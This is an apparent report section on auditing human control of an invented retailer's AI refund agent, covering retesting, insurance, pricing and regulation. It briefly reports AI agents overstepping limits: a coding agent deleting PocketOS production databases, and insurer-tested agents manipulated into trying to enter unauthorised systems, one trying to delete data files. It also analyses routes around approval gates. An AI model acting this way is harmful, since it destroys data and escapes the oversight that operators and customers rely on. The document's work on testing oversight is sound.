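The conclusion lapses when readers no longer have reason to think that the deployment works as it did from June to October, though the finding about those months remains true. AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control or an earlier conclusion. The list below applies that definition to the retailer. AIUC's own list also covers hosting, new groups of customers and newly discovered threats.

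| Change | Example in the invented refund case | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates the model under the same product name | Whether the agent sends approved refunds correctly, and the catch rate, because the agent writes the summaries |
| Prompt | New wording makes the agent more generous about late returns | The share of proposals that are wrong |
| Tools | The agent can now issue gift cards | The map, and every gate on the new route |
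| Permissions | The fraud-checking agent gets a new credential | Bypass routes |
| Threshold | The retailer raises $200 to $500 | Refunds just below, at and above the new limit, and losses below it |
| Staffing | Half the experienced reviewers leave | Reading time, competence and catch rate |
| Volume | The queue doubles in December | Reading time and catch rate |
| Incident or near miss | The approval screen fails for an hour | The failed control, and every route that shares its software |

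A change in volume is easy to overlook because nobody changes any settings. If the queue doubled to 4,000 refunds and the rota stayed at 20 hours, reviewers would have 18 seconds for each refund.

Companies have a reason to call a change minor, because a material change means more testing. The auditor should ask for the full change history and check a sample of the changes the retailer classed as minor. A new colour on the approval button is probably minor, but a new default that selects "approve" in advance is material, even if the history records both as "screen update".

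Reviewers can also lose skill without any change that a company would log. Wu and colleagues add that junior staff may never acquire that skill once agents take over the routine work. The conclusion therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes that would make it lapse.

The IAASB requires auditors to respond if they later learn of facts that might have changed their report. It doesn't require them to keep testing after the report's date. The contract should therefore require the retailer to tell the auditor, and anyone relying on the report, about material changes.

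### Targeted retests, continuous checks and audit cycles

A change to one part of a deployment doesn't always require a full audit. AIUC prefers targeted reassessment where the company being audited can show which parts the change doesn't affect. After a change of model, for example, the auditor would repeat the seeded test but could rely on earlier tests of fixed code if the code and its settings haven't changed. If the company can't show which parts are unaffected, the auditor has to test everything the change might have affected.

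Between audits, the retailer can run several checks automatically:

- Each morning, match the night's payments to approvals.
- Each day, compare the live settings and credentials with those in the report.
- Each week, compare the scheduled review hours with the length of the queue.
- Each month, place a few seeded errors among the real cases.

These checks belong to the retailer, so the auditor should test them too. One way is to send an unapproved $201 refund to an account that the auditor controls and see whether anyone raises an alarm the next morning. The auditor could also receive the alerts directly, in case the retailer starts ignoring them.

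Quarterly audits are easiest to justify for failures that nobody notices. Suppose someone creates another bypass like the retry job at a random time between audits. With annual audits, it would run for six months on average and pay 900 large refunds without review. Auditing every quarter, the interval that AIUC-1 sets for outside tests of tool calls, would cut the average to about six weeks and 225 refunds. The daily match would find the bypass after one night and about five refunds.

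Quarterly results are less useful for measuring reviewers because ten seeded errors a month give only 30 a quarter. If reviewers caught 18 of them, the 95% range for their catch rate would be about 42% to 75%, so even a fall to 12 the next quarter could be chance. A full year gives 120 seeded errors and, at the same 60% catch rate, a range of about 51% to 68%. The retailer could have the auditor test payment routes and permissions every quarter but judge the catch rate on the latest 12 months of seeded errors, restarting the count whenever the model, the screen or the review team changes substantially.

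## How insurers use the findings

An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes needs to know how often they are likely to happen and how much they could cost. The audit of the invented retailer's refund agent provides some of this information. Its findings could affect the retailer's insurance application, the policy's price, exclusions and conditions, and any dispute after a loss. But the retailer first has to find a policy that covers what its agent does.

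### What insurers cover

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes two trends in the insurance market, one of which is to exclude AI-related losses from liability policies. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, released its first generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The main one, CG 40 47, removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims that AI causes. Large insurers have also asked regulators to approve exclusions for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The broadest would exclude any claim that results from using AI in any form.

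Leading cyber insurers are adding policy wording to confirm that their cover for security failures still applies when AI is the cause, and that a payment made on a deepfaked instruction counts as transfer fraud.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will often be one of several causes of an ordinary loss, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the others. Suppose a thief sends the invented retailer a forged receipt, the agent recommends a refund and a reviewer approves it. An insurer could refuse the claim under a broad AI exclusion, although a person made the final decision and the same receipt might have fooled a clerk.

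A cyber policy that includes AI might not cover the refund agent either. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, using a valid credential that had too many permissions. Salangsang points out that cyber policies are usually worded to cover losses caused by an intruder, and this case had none. A wrong refund raises the same problem, because the retailer has authorised its agent to pay refunds. Hinton (2026), in *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment*, gives a similar example from an identity-verification company, in which an agent with a $5,000 limit sends $4,000 that the account's owner never meant to pay. Where AI cover exists, it may be small. A company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim.

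*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell AI-specific policies covering risks such as a model that performs worse than expected or produces false information. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing the wording of their ordinary cyber policies with autonomous systems in mind. Phil Dawson of Armilla said in an article from TPI Media Group that companies use advanced AI "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". If so, insurers will increasingly have to price cover for agents whose actions no human approves.

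The broker Lockton warned in November that autonomous transactions could change how insurers assess and price risks as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). This is a forecast, and prices may not have changed yet, but it gives underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to insure a risk, a reason to ask for measurements of how well those safeguards work. Two retailers could both report that a person approves large refunds, even though one team catches 90% of errors and the other 60%.

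### What the application says about controls

The closest precedent for a misplaced control involved multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 Travelers insured International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, against cyberattacks. ICS had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access to its systems. Attackers hit the company with ransomware that May.

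Travelers sued in July to void the policy from its start. It alleged that the extra login check protected only the firewall, not the server the attackers had reached. The two sides agreed within weeks to cancel the policy, so the court never ruled whether ICS's answer was false or whether it mattered enough to void the policy.

The retailer would risk the same dispute if it wrote on an application that a person approves every refund above $200. Its approval screen works, but a night-time retry job bypasses it for 7% of large refunds. If fraudsters took $200,000 through that job, the insurer could make much the same argument as Travelers. Ignorance of the job might be no defense. Illinois law, for example, lets an insurer void a policy over an innocent misstatement that materially affected the risk.

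An audit helps here by replacing one broad answer with several narrow ones. Salangsang advises companies to find out which documents will affect their terms, such as an AI usage policy, an inventory of tools or a risk assessment. Those are easy to collect but say little about whether a control works. AIUC's response to the FSB suggests better measures of exposure, including the largest amounts an agent can move, how fast it can move them, and how long the company needs to detect and reverse a mistake. An underwriter who had read the refund audit might ask:

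- Which credentials can pay a refund, and what is the limit on each?
- What share of last quarter's large refunds has a matching approval in a complete log?
- How many seeded errors did reviewers catch, and out of how many?
- How long does it take to stop every payment, including those from scheduled jobs?

If an audit contradicts what a company told its insurer about human control of its AI agents, the company can't repeat that answer in good faith. That might tempt some companies to postpone an audit until after they renew their insurance. An insurer can reduce the temptation by offering better terms to applicants who find and close a way around the controls, even if the finding looks bad at first.

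### Conditions, exclusions and claims

Public examples of an insurance policy that requires a person to approve an agent's payments are hard to find. The nearest established wording is in crime insurance. If a fraudster tricks staff into making a transfer, many crime policies cover it only if someone verified the instruction first, for example by phoning the supposed sender on a known number. In *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage* (Snape, 2026), a specialist at the broker HUB says that the outcome of a claim can depend on who transfers the money and on verification procedures.

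If a retailer's insurance policy requires an employee to verify a payment, a check by its fraud-checking AI agent may not count. It is also unclear whether a reviewer who clicks "approve" without opening the order record has verified the payment. The retailer should settle both questions with its insurer before signing the policy.

Other policies have tied cover to the controls described in the application. Columbia Casualty insured Cottage Health, a California hospital group, under a policy that excluded losses from failure to maintain those controls. After a data leak, Columbia sued in 2015 to recover what it had paid. A court dismissed the suit because the policy required the parties to try mediation first. Under similar wording, the retailer might lose its cover if it cut review hours in December, even if its application was accurate in June.

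A condition is fairer if the retailer can be sure of meeting it. No retailer can promise that its reviewers will catch every wrong refund, but it can promise to keep a spending limit switched on. For the refund agent, an invented condition might read:

> The insured will limit the retry job to $5,000 a night, match each day's card refunds above $200 to recorded approvals, and report any unmatched payment to the insurer within five working days.

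This wording requires the retailer to report an unmatched refund, but doesn't void the policy because of one. It also gives the insurer early warning of a new bypass.

If a policy excludes every use of AI, an audit does not restore coverage, because the exclusion applies however good the controls are. The audit could help the retailer negotiate a narrower exclusion, such as one for payments that lack a recorded approval. Whether the insurer pays a claim could then depend on how complete the approval log is.

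After a loss, the logs can affect the size of the payout. Suppose a retailer's policy has a $50,000 deductible, which the retailer bears on each event before the insurer pays anything. If 500 false refunds of $400 go out in one night, the insurer pays $150,000 if they count as one event, but nothing if they count as 500, because each loss is below the deductible. The logs could show that the refunds had the same cause, but the policy's definition of an event would still determine how they are counted.

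Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that disputes over conventional policies may already be forming. The audit report could count against the retailer in such a dispute. If the report gave the finance director until 31 December to close the bypass and the job was still running in February, the insurer would have proof in writing that the retailer knew about the bypass.

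### AIUC-1 and its controls on people

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to connect an audit with insurance. AgentCertified describes it as the first published standard that links audit results for agents to the price of cover. According to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, the January 2026 version has 49 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC updates the standard quarterly, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing, still treated the January version as the latest in mid-2026. An underwriter should therefore check which version a certificate refers to.

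Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) explains how certification works. Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC authorised to assess companies against the standard. The company first chooses which agents to include. AIUC then looks for gaps in their controls and helps to fix them. Next, it runs adversarial tests on the agents for problems such as leaked data, false statements and unsafe tool calls. Finally, the audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

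Six of the controls bear most directly on whether people control an agent's actions.

| Control | What AIUC-1 asks for | What it leaves open in the invented refund case |
|---|---|---|
| C007, flag high-risk outputs | Automatic alerts so that a person can review the output | Whether the payment waits for the review |
| C009, real-time feedback and intervention | Ways for users to give feedback and for people to step in | Whether anyone steps in before the 4 a.m. batch |
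| D003, restrict unsafe tool calls | Safeguards against unauthorised actions and restricted data access | Whether a program outside the agent can pay |
| D004, third-party testing of tool calls | Outside tests at least every three months | Whether reviewers catch a wrong refund that the agent was allowed to propose |
| E004, assign accountability | A named person and recorded approvals for system changes that need formal review | Who approved each refund |
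| E015, log model activity | Logs of the system's processes, actions and outputs | Whether the log is complete and includes reviewers' decisions |

E004 concerns changes to the system, such as a new prompt, though it is easy to mistake for a rule about approving refunds. A company could meet it while its agent pays refunds without approval.

An alert under C007 can arrive after the money has gone, although the control sounds closer to an approval gate. *Flag high risk outputs*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces the control's detailed text and lists the control as optional. A company that adopts it has to define high-risk outputs and set up software to detect them, while workflows for human review are only a supplement. The typical evidence for these workflows is a written procedure or the configuration of a ticketing system, and the text does not require any measure of how many errors the reviewers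 catch.

For tool calls, AIUC's refund example starts with restrictions on which tools the agent can use, limits on transactions, and records of each call. It includes human approval (D003.4) only "where selected as a supplemental control", so the certificate doesn't establish that a person must approve any of the agent's calls.

A spending limit can be a reasonable way to reduce losses, since it acts on every refund, while the retailer's reviewers miss 40% of seeded errors. But the certificate isn't evidence that a person approves every refund above $200. If the company selected D003.4, the underwriter should ask whether anyone tested the approval gate by rejecting an action and checking that it didn't happen.

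At the invented retailer, a quarterly test of tool calls would have a good chance of finding that the fraud-checking agent can send payments, because doing so is outside its intended job. The test would probably miss the retry job, which isn't part of the agent and makes no tool calls. It also wouldn't measure the reviewers' catch rate. AIUC-1 therefore covers some bypass routes well but provides little evidence on the fourth claim, that reviewers catch wrong proposals.

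The certificate lasts 12 months, and the company has to pass quarterly tests to keep it. According to Mindgard, AIUC has published no procedure for what happens after a failed test, such as how long the company has to repair the fault. An insurer should therefore put its own rule for failed tests in the policy. It should also ask for the latest test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

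### The first policy and the accountants' partnership

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to earn the AIUC-1 certificate, according to Mindgard. In February 2026 it became the first to buy insurance backed by AIUC-1, AgentCertified reports. This shows that a company can use an audit to get insurance, but one policy for voice agents is little guide to what an insurer would charge for an agent that moves money.

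An insurer may also learn little about a vendor's customers from the vendor's certificate. If the hypothetical retailer bought its agent from a certified vendor, the audit might not have covered the retailer's payment credential, its reviewers or the retry job. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has considerable freedom to choose what is audited.

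In October 2026 AIUC announced a partnership with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations will offer an assurance certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the widely used report on service companies' controls.

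The partnership could strengthen oversight of the auditors. Zeltser had noted that AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, so the standard depends on AIUC's own authority. An established professional body could set rules on competence and independence and discipline auditors who break them. AIUC would still have a conflict of interest from its insurance business unless the partners also separated the testing from the sale of policies.

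### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The customer also chooses the audit firm, which gives the firm a reason to be easy to work with.

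AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, because losses on certified agents would hurt it. A rating agency could give a bad bond a good grade without having to cover the bondholders' losses, but an insurer that certified a dangerous agent would have to pay the claims.

AIUC may not pay claims itself. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is an underwriting agent for a licensed insurer, not a licensed insurer itself, and names Beazley as a partner. If so, the licensed insurer pays the claims, while AIUC sets the price and earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are.

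AIUC's incentive to certify carefully depends partly on how much of its pay is tied to claims. Suppose, as an invented example, that it earned a fixed $15,000 on a $100,000 premium and another $5,000 if claims stayed low. If it certified a badly controlled agent, it would risk the $5,000 but still receive the $15,000 and any certification fee. It would have a stronger long-term reason to be careful, because its partner could stop backing its policies after heavy losses. But large claims are rare, so that pressure might take years to have an effect.

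Before the audit, AIUC's team helps the customer fix gaps and then tests the repaired system, so it is partly checking its own advice. By the earlier criterion for technical independence, this is a weakness even if AIUC runs every test honestly. Schellman says it doesn't advise the companies it audits, which helps, but it relies on AIUC for the technical tests.

An insurer can still use the certificate despite these concerns. The tests may find real faults, and an honest report on an agent's permissions is useful whoever sells the policy. For a large policy, the insurer could choose and pay someone else to repeat a few of the tests, much as the Gujarat regulator had some of its auditors' emissions readings checked.

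### Whether audit results predict losses

Insurers have faced this question before, when pricing cyber insurance. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined policies filed with US state regulators and found that insurers varied widely in how carefully they set prices. Some had so little data that they relied on competitors' prices or on prices for other kinds of insurance.

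In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), Marsh, then called Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by removing unneeded services and tightening settings, were less than a fifth as likely to have had an incident as those that hadn't. Multi-factor authentication was associated with a reduction of only about 30%, and the study found that it worked well only when it covered all critical data, remote logins and administrator accounts.

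This is good evidence that information about controls can help predict cyber losses, and that partial coverage weakens a control, as the ICS case suggested. Hardening may not have caused the whole difference, because companies that harden their systems probably do other things well too. The companies also answered the questions themselves, so the study can't show how much an outside auditor would add.

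No comparable data exist for AI agents. Doyle described "very limited claim activity to date" in October, and an insurer can't compare audited agents with unaudited ones until enough of them have caused losses. Salangsang notes that it took a decade of claims to settle what cyber insurance wording meant, and says AI wording is in its second year.

An insurer would need many policies to compare losses between well-controlled and poorly controlled agents. Suppose well-controlled agents have a 2% chance of a large loss each year and poorly controlled ones have a 4% chance. The insurer would need to observe about 1,140 policies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Few insurers are likely to cover that many similar agents soon.

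Near misses could provide evidence faster than losses because they happen more often. AIUC has suggested that companies classify incidents and near misses the same way, recording the source of the failure, how long detection took and which control limited the damage. If insurers collected these reports alongside catch rates and the number of open bypass routes, they could learn which audit results matter. A company might hesitate to report near misses to the insurer that sets its premium, so the data would be more reliable if a neutral body held it.

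### Pricing the refund agent

The audit estimated that the invented retailer loses $7,600 a month on wrong large refunds, or about $91,000 a year. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone puts the annual loss anywhere from roughly $68,000 to $118,000. An underwriter could start from the $91,000 estimate, but insuring these losses would make little sense. If 30% of the premium went on costs and profit, the retailer would pay about $130,000 a year to get $91,000 back.

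The retailer would do better to spend about $1,000 a month on more review time, if the catch rate rises as hoped. Insurers normally expect the customer to bear losses this regular. With a $50,000 deductible on each event, the insurer would pay nothing for isolated wrong refunds of $400.

The insurer is mainly selling protection against a very bad night or month. If the retry job paid 500 false claims, the insurer would owe $150,000 after the deductible. Let q be the expected number of such nights in a year:

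expected payout = q × $150,000

The expected payout is $1,500 a year if q is 0.01 and $15,000 if q is 0.1. The underwriter can't determine from the audit which value is closer. Auditors found no such night between June and October, but by the zero-failure rule, five months without one are compatible with as many as seven a year. The retailer would need about 30 years without one to support a rate below one in ten years.

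An insurer could instead combine a year of records from 30 similar retailers, but only if their losses are independent. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) raises the possibility that a shared model could cause losses at many companies at once. Suppose a model update raises the share of wrong proposals from 2% to 20% for a month. With the same catch rate and the bypass still open, the retailer would lose $76,000. If the policy treated these errors as one event, the insurer would owe the retailer $26,000, or a total of $2.6 million if 100 of its customers used the same model in the same way.

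According to Salangsang, an executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake. Some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, so the retailer might have no cover in the worst case.

The audit is more useful for estimating how large a loss could be than how often it will happen. For each route on the map, the underwriter can multiply the value of a refund by the number the route can send in an hour and the number of hours before someone would stop it. If the fraud-checking agent could send 100 refunds of $400 an hour and nobody stopped it for eight hours, the loss would be $320,000. Taking away the agent's permission to pay would remove that possibility. The $5,000 nightly cap on the retry job would keep the most it could lose in a night well below the deductible,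 so the underwriter wouldn't need to estimate q for that route.

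## How regulators and courts use the findings

Regulators and judges have to apply a rule, unlike insurers, who can decide for themselves what an audit is worth. Few rules on AI require an independent audit of human control, but most raise a question that an audit could help answer, such as whether people can oversee a system or whether a person really made a decision.

| Rule | What the authority wants to know | Independent audit |
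|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether people can oversee a high-risk system, and whether its user has given that job to competent people | Outside assessment required for a few kinds of product, absent for the companies that use them |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Whether a person or a machine made a significant decision | Not required, but usable as evidence |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Not required, but usable as evidence |
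| California privacy rules | Whether the reviewer meets a three-part definition | Not required, but usable as evidence |
| California employment rules | Whether a hiring tool discriminates | Not required, but testing expressly counts as evidence |
| Financial Stability Board practices | How a financial firm manages AI | Suggested for suppliers, and not binding |
| US bank model-risk guidance | How a bank checks its models | Absent for agents, which fall outside it |
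| US insurance commissioners' AI supplement | How an insurer uses and oversees AI | Not required, but an insurer could offer one with its answers |
| New York City hiring-tool law | Whether a tool selects fewer people of one sex or race | Required every year |

Most of these rules cover decisions about loans, jobs or insurance, so they don't apply to the invented retailer's refund agent. If the retailer also let the agent recommend which customers may pay in instalments, with a person signing off every refusal, the retailer would face much stricter rules, because European and Californian law both treat credit as a serious matter.

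### Rules on design and use

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set out detailed duties on human oversight, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, price life insurance or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that builds the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. A retailer that built its own instalment agent would probably be both provider and deployer.

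An auditor's tests match the human oversight duties in the EU AI Act fairly well. Rejecting one of the agent's proposals shows whether a reviewer can overrule it, an emergency-stop test shows whether anyone can halt it, and giving reviewers old cases with known answers shows whether they are competent. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so it is unclear whether a team that catches 60% of errors would comply.

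The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An auditor would check whether both people rely on the same summary.

For most high-risk uses, including credit and hiring, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A biometric provider can assess itself only if it follows official standards, so until those standards exist, it must use an outside body. Even an outside assessor examines the product without visiting the deployer, so no one independently checks whether a lender's reviewers have time to read the files.

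A provider that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but the work has run late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, lists the delay to the standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems among the reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

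The same regulation postponed the duties themselves. Those for credit, hiring and similar uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*. They now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company audited in 2026 can therefore use the findings to prepare, but it can't yet be in breach of Article 14 or 26.

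The Act used to require all companies, including those with a refund agent, to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, a requirement that is easier to satisfy with a training course. But a course gives an auditor little evidence of whether a reviewer can spot a bad refund.

### Rules that depend on whether a person decides

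Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

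A company can avoid these limits by having a person make the decision. This makes the reviewer legally useful to the company even if they catch no errors, so courts have had to consider what the reviewer contributes to the decision.

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender decided. The German court hearing the case found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

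The retailer's instalment agent could be in the same position if reviewers nearly always follow its recommendations. Agreement alone doesn't prove this, since careful reviewers would also agree with an agent that was nearly always right. An auditor could test the recommendation's influence by giving the same 100 old applications to two similar groups of reviewers, with every file marked "refuse" for one group and "accept" for the other. If the first group refuses 70% and the second 15%, the recommendation changed the result in about 55% of cases, with a 95% range of roughly 44% to 66% if the two groups' answers are treated as independent samples. Reviewers who ignored the recommendation would refuse about the same share in both groups. No court has set a figure at which influence becomes too strong, but this result would be more useful to a judge than a statement that staff use their own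 judgement.

The UK and California have written definitions of human involvement into their rules.

| Law | Test of human involvement | What follows if the reviewer fails it |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | The decision must not rest solely on automated processing | The company needs one of the three exceptions |
| UK data act | Human involvement must be "meaningful" | The company may usually go ahead, but must inform the person and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the decision |
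| California privacy rules | The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The company must give notice, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out |

The UK rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. They are looser than the European rules in most cases but keep tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, companies must consider how far the decision relied on profiling (automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Until they do, the ICO toolkit's conditions, such as enough time and real independence, are a sensible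 starting point for an auditor.

California's definition is the easiest of the three to audit. It comes from the state privacy agency's rules, which cover credit, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Suppose the retailer's instalment reviewers worked like its refund reviewers, with 36 seconds for a file that takes 90 seconds to read. They would be unable to read at least 60% of the files in full. A reviewer who hasn't looked at the relevant information can't have analysed it, so the retailer could tell from its staff rota that it would probably fail the second part of the definition for most of its decisions.

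A company can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The auditor would then need to test the appeals team too. The same package of rules requires many larger businesses to have an annual independent cybersecurity audit, but for automated decisions it relies on businesses' own risk assessments.

Under separate Californian employment rules, in force since October 2025, testing a tool for bias, or failing to test it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence against one. Courts can consider how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. An audit could therefore count against an employer that commissioned it and ignored a bad result. These rules concern discrimination and don't cover how often a human reviewer catches an error.

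### How a nominal reviewer changed a court's decision

Evidence about reviewers can decide a case, as in a dispute between Uber and some of its drivers. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that software only flagged suspicious activity, which a risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted that people had made the decisions, so Article 22 didn't apply.

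In April 2023 the appeal court reached the opposite conclusion. It found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and that the drivers had no chance to put their case to anyone. The court considered the human role little more than "purely symbolic". Uber therefore had to give the drivers information about the logic behind automated decisions, which the earlier ruling had not required.

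The two courts disagreed about how much two approving employees prove. An audit could have given them better evidence:

- what the employees opened before deciding, and how long they spent on each file
- how often they cleared a driver whom the software had flagged, and why
- whether they could tell real fraud from an innocent pattern in old cases with known answers
- whether they followed the software when an auditor reversed its recommendation

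Uber might have won the appeal if the team had done well on these tests. Poor results would have strengthened the drivers' case, which rested partly on gaps in Uber's evidence.

A company's own promises can also make human review a legal duty. In the United States, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that its insurance business used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed. The insurer had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, so letting an algorithm make them could break the contract. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage.

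No special AI law covers the refund agent, but contract and consumer law can still apply. If the retailer tells customers that a person approves every refund above $200, that statement could become part of its contract with them. It could also be misleading under consumer law, because 7% of those refunds go out with no approval. A customer would still have to show that the statement mattered. A customer whose valid claim was refused by a hurried reviewer has a better complaint than one whose large refund came through the retry job without a review, because the second customer lost nothing.

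### What financial supervisors ask for

Supervisors of banks and insurers can question a firm before anyone has suffered a loss. They usually want to see how the firm governs its systems, so they are an obvious audience for an audit report.

The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices are the broadest international guidance on this. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that they aren't binding, and firms can adapt them to their size and risk. The final version, published on 15 October, includes a case study of a large life insurer. In testing, the insurer found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

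The FSB's June draft distinguished meaningful oversight from the "tick-the-box" kind. It described oversight as meaningful when people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. For agents that make payments, the draft suggested:

- approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value
- keeping agents away from payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment
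- records of every transaction
- checks on whether staff approve everything the agent proposes

The second of these would have removed the unused bypass routes at the invented retailer, since neither the main agent nor the fraud checker would hold a payment credential. It wouldn't have affected the retry job, which is an ordinary program.

The last suggestion is sound but incomplete, because a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping. The draft also proposed rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight and assigning monitoring after launch to people who didn't build the system. Both measures would make a deployment more likely to pass a seeded test.

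Design Pty, a respondent to the consultation, raised a larger objection, that the draft relies on human approval but doesn't explain how a firm should obtain, record and later check it. A bank could adopt the suggested threshold and still have the same fault as the workflow tools in which both buttons let the action through. The tests of rejection, withdrawal and restart would fill this gap.

The FSB's final version strengthened the advice on agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee riskier uses more closely. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "do not reason like humans". The change makes sense for auditors too, because a manager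 can reasonably expect an experienced employee to mention that a payment looks odd, but an agent may simply retry it.

The draft was fairly modest on independent assurance. It said firms may, where appropriate, use independent auditors for their AI suppliers, or pooled audits, in which several customers share the work of examining one supplier. A pooled audit could give a bank access to a model provider that would refuse an audit by that bank alone. For a firm's own systems, AIUC pointed out that the draft already provides for checks by internal audit and by a risk team separate from developers. AIUC wanted these checks to end in a written conclusion about each risky deployment, with its limits and conditions. That would link a general AI policy to evidence about a particular payment agent.

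On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7, the 2011 letter in which regulators asked banks to have informed, objective people challenge their models. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

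The model risk management guidance, SR 26-2, doesn't cover AI agents. The OCC, which supervises national banks, explains that generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the difficult questions themselves. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies still planned in July to ask the public for information on such systems. A bank that lets an agent settle card disputes still has a general duty to operate safely, and an audit would help show that it meets that duty. But the guidance gives the bank's examiner no specific test to apply to the people who review the agent's work.

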